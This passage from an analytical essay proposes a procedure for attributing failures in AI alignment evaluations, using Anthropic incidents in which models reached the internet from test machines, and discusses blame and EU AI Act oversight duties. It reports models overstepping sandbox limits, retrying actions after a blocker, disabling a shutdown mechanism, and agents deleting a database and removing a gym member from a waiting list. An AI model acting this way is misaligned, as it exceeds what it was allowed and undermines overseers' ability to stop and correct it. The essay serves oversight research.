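Part of the dispute is about the word "misaligned". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a bad action as misalignment only if the AI system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. Opus 4.7 might only have made a mistake by that definition, since it usually answered that it had permission. The evidence about Mythos 5 is unclear, because Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak signs that it doubted its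 own statements. Anthropic's verdict does not depend on the model knowing that it was doing wrong, because a model can be biased or reckless without that knowledge.

The three-question test avoids this difficulty, because a component fault requires only that the model fell below a reasonable expectation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic had already conceded in July that a human participant going to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. There was also a human component fault, since the people responsible meant to isolate the environment but failed. The incident was probably an interaction error as well, because it would have been realistic to add monitoring that halted the run when the model reached the internet. A list of permitted systems at the start might not have been enough, given how quickly the reminder lost its effect on Mythos 5.

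These conclusions depend largely on Anthropic's investigation of its own models. AI models graded most of the results and simulated many of the responses in the reruns. The resumed transcripts also contained earlier bad behaviour that a model might continue. Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff.

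### A procedure for attributing a failure

The Anthropic case suggests how to investigate a failure in an alignment evaluation without deciding in advance what caused it.

1. *Record the configuration as it was.* Check what the model could in fact reach and do, because the prompt may be wrong. Test whether the commands for stopping or asking for help work. Save the transcript and the state of the files, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends, since investigators cannot rerun an incident without them. If the model used a live website, another model may have to simulate its responses.

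2. *Rerun the failure under altered configurations.* Wang and colleagues propose keeping the model and task fixed, varying the configuration, and asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure, and who else it affected. In one of their incidents, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. An evaluation that asked only about the agent's user would have missed that harm. Run each version many times, because even if a failure never occurs in *n* independent reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 15% after 20 reruns and 1% after 300.

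3. *Repeat the test with real users where the stakes justify it.* They probably do when an action is irreversible or could harm outsiders. HAS-Bench and ImpactBench used simulated people, who are cheaper but can behave differently. For an agent that runs alone for hours, the people to test are the staff who supervise it. Nobody stopped the Anthropic incidents while they were happening, and the company found the January one only in August. A test could measure how long the staff on duty take to notice such a run and halt it.

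4. *Report every sufficient remedy.* A remedy is sufficient if it would have prevented the failure without any other change, or made it acceptably rare. List partial remedies separately. When both the model and the interface change, publish the full two-by-two table of error rates.

5. *Assign each remedy an owner.* The owner is whoever can make the change and check that it works, not necessarily whoever is to blame.

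For the Anthropic incidents, the last two steps might produce this list.

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test machines from the internet | Sufficient in all four incidents | The partner that built the environment, with a check by Anthropic |
| Halt any run that reaches the internet unexpectedly | Probably sufficient, since Anthropic's new monitors reliably caught such behaviour in tests | Anthropic's evaluation staff |
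| Provide a working command for ending the task | Probably sufficient in the fourth incident, and effective in reruns of another | Whoever maintains the harness |
| State which systems are within the exercise | Partial, because reminders soon lost much of their effect | Whoever writes the prompts |
| Train models to accept that some tasks are impossible | Partial, with an average biased-reasoning score of 2.8 instead of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 | Anthropic's training staff |

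Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Mythos 5 with some exercises of this kind, but it released a version trained without them because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

Whether a remedy works can also depend on why the model misbehaved. If a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. A model deliberately evading oversight will look for a way around the filter. Anthropic saw a milder version of this difference when testing an automatic blocker designed for its coding product. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real system, whereas Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and had to be blocked again. A rerun should therefore continue past the first block.

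Someone with no stake in the answer should review the most serious cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

### Blaming the user and excusing the model

A developer can use the idea of an interaction error to blame users. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

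Contracts can produce the same result. In 2009, Koppel, who led the best-known study of order-entry errors, and David Kreda described how American health software vendors used "hold harmless" clauses to shift liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when the users had followed the vendor's instructions. The vendors argued that clinicians are trained professionals who should catch the software's mistakes. This argument is reasonable when the screen shows the wrong dose beside the right one, but not when the software has hidden the information a clinician would need.

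The questions from Wang and colleagues help guard against this misuse. Before blaming a user, an investigator should have to show that the user could have seen the problem and had time to stop it. Nobody, however attentive, could have stopped the Cursor agent that deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds.

The opposite misuse is to blame a bad model's failures on how it was deployed. This mistake is easy to make because many failures disappear with some change of wording. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour had a more benign explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. That is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but it does not make the original behaviour acceptable, since the models had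 already been told to allow the shutdown.

An investigator can guard against this excuse by asking how unusual the failing configuration was and how much work the remedy would be for the people who deploy the model. Misbehavior that occurs only when the model has false information and no way to stop is due in large part to the configuration. But if the model behaves well only when somebody repeats the rules every few turns, the model is at fault, because few deployers will do that.

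Excusing a bad model will often be the worse mistake for a developer, because the same model may go into thousands of products, whereas repairing a test environment protects only that environment. But repairing the environment is easier and may also be more dependable. A machine with no network connection cannot reach the internet whatever the model does, while even the improved Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs of a simulated version of the exercise. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, since the test tried to provoke such behaviour, but 31% is far too high to justify relying on training alone.

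### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk AI systems responsible for part of this problem. Article 14 requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

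The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone who has to comply will need to check the version in force. Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, not every chatbot or agent.

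The duty concerning automation bias is modest, because the experiments with Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan suggest that being aware of the bias does not reliably prevent it. A provider that only adds a warning may therefore leave most of these errors in place. The requirements that people be able to override and stop the system are more promising, provided that someone tests whether people can do so in time.
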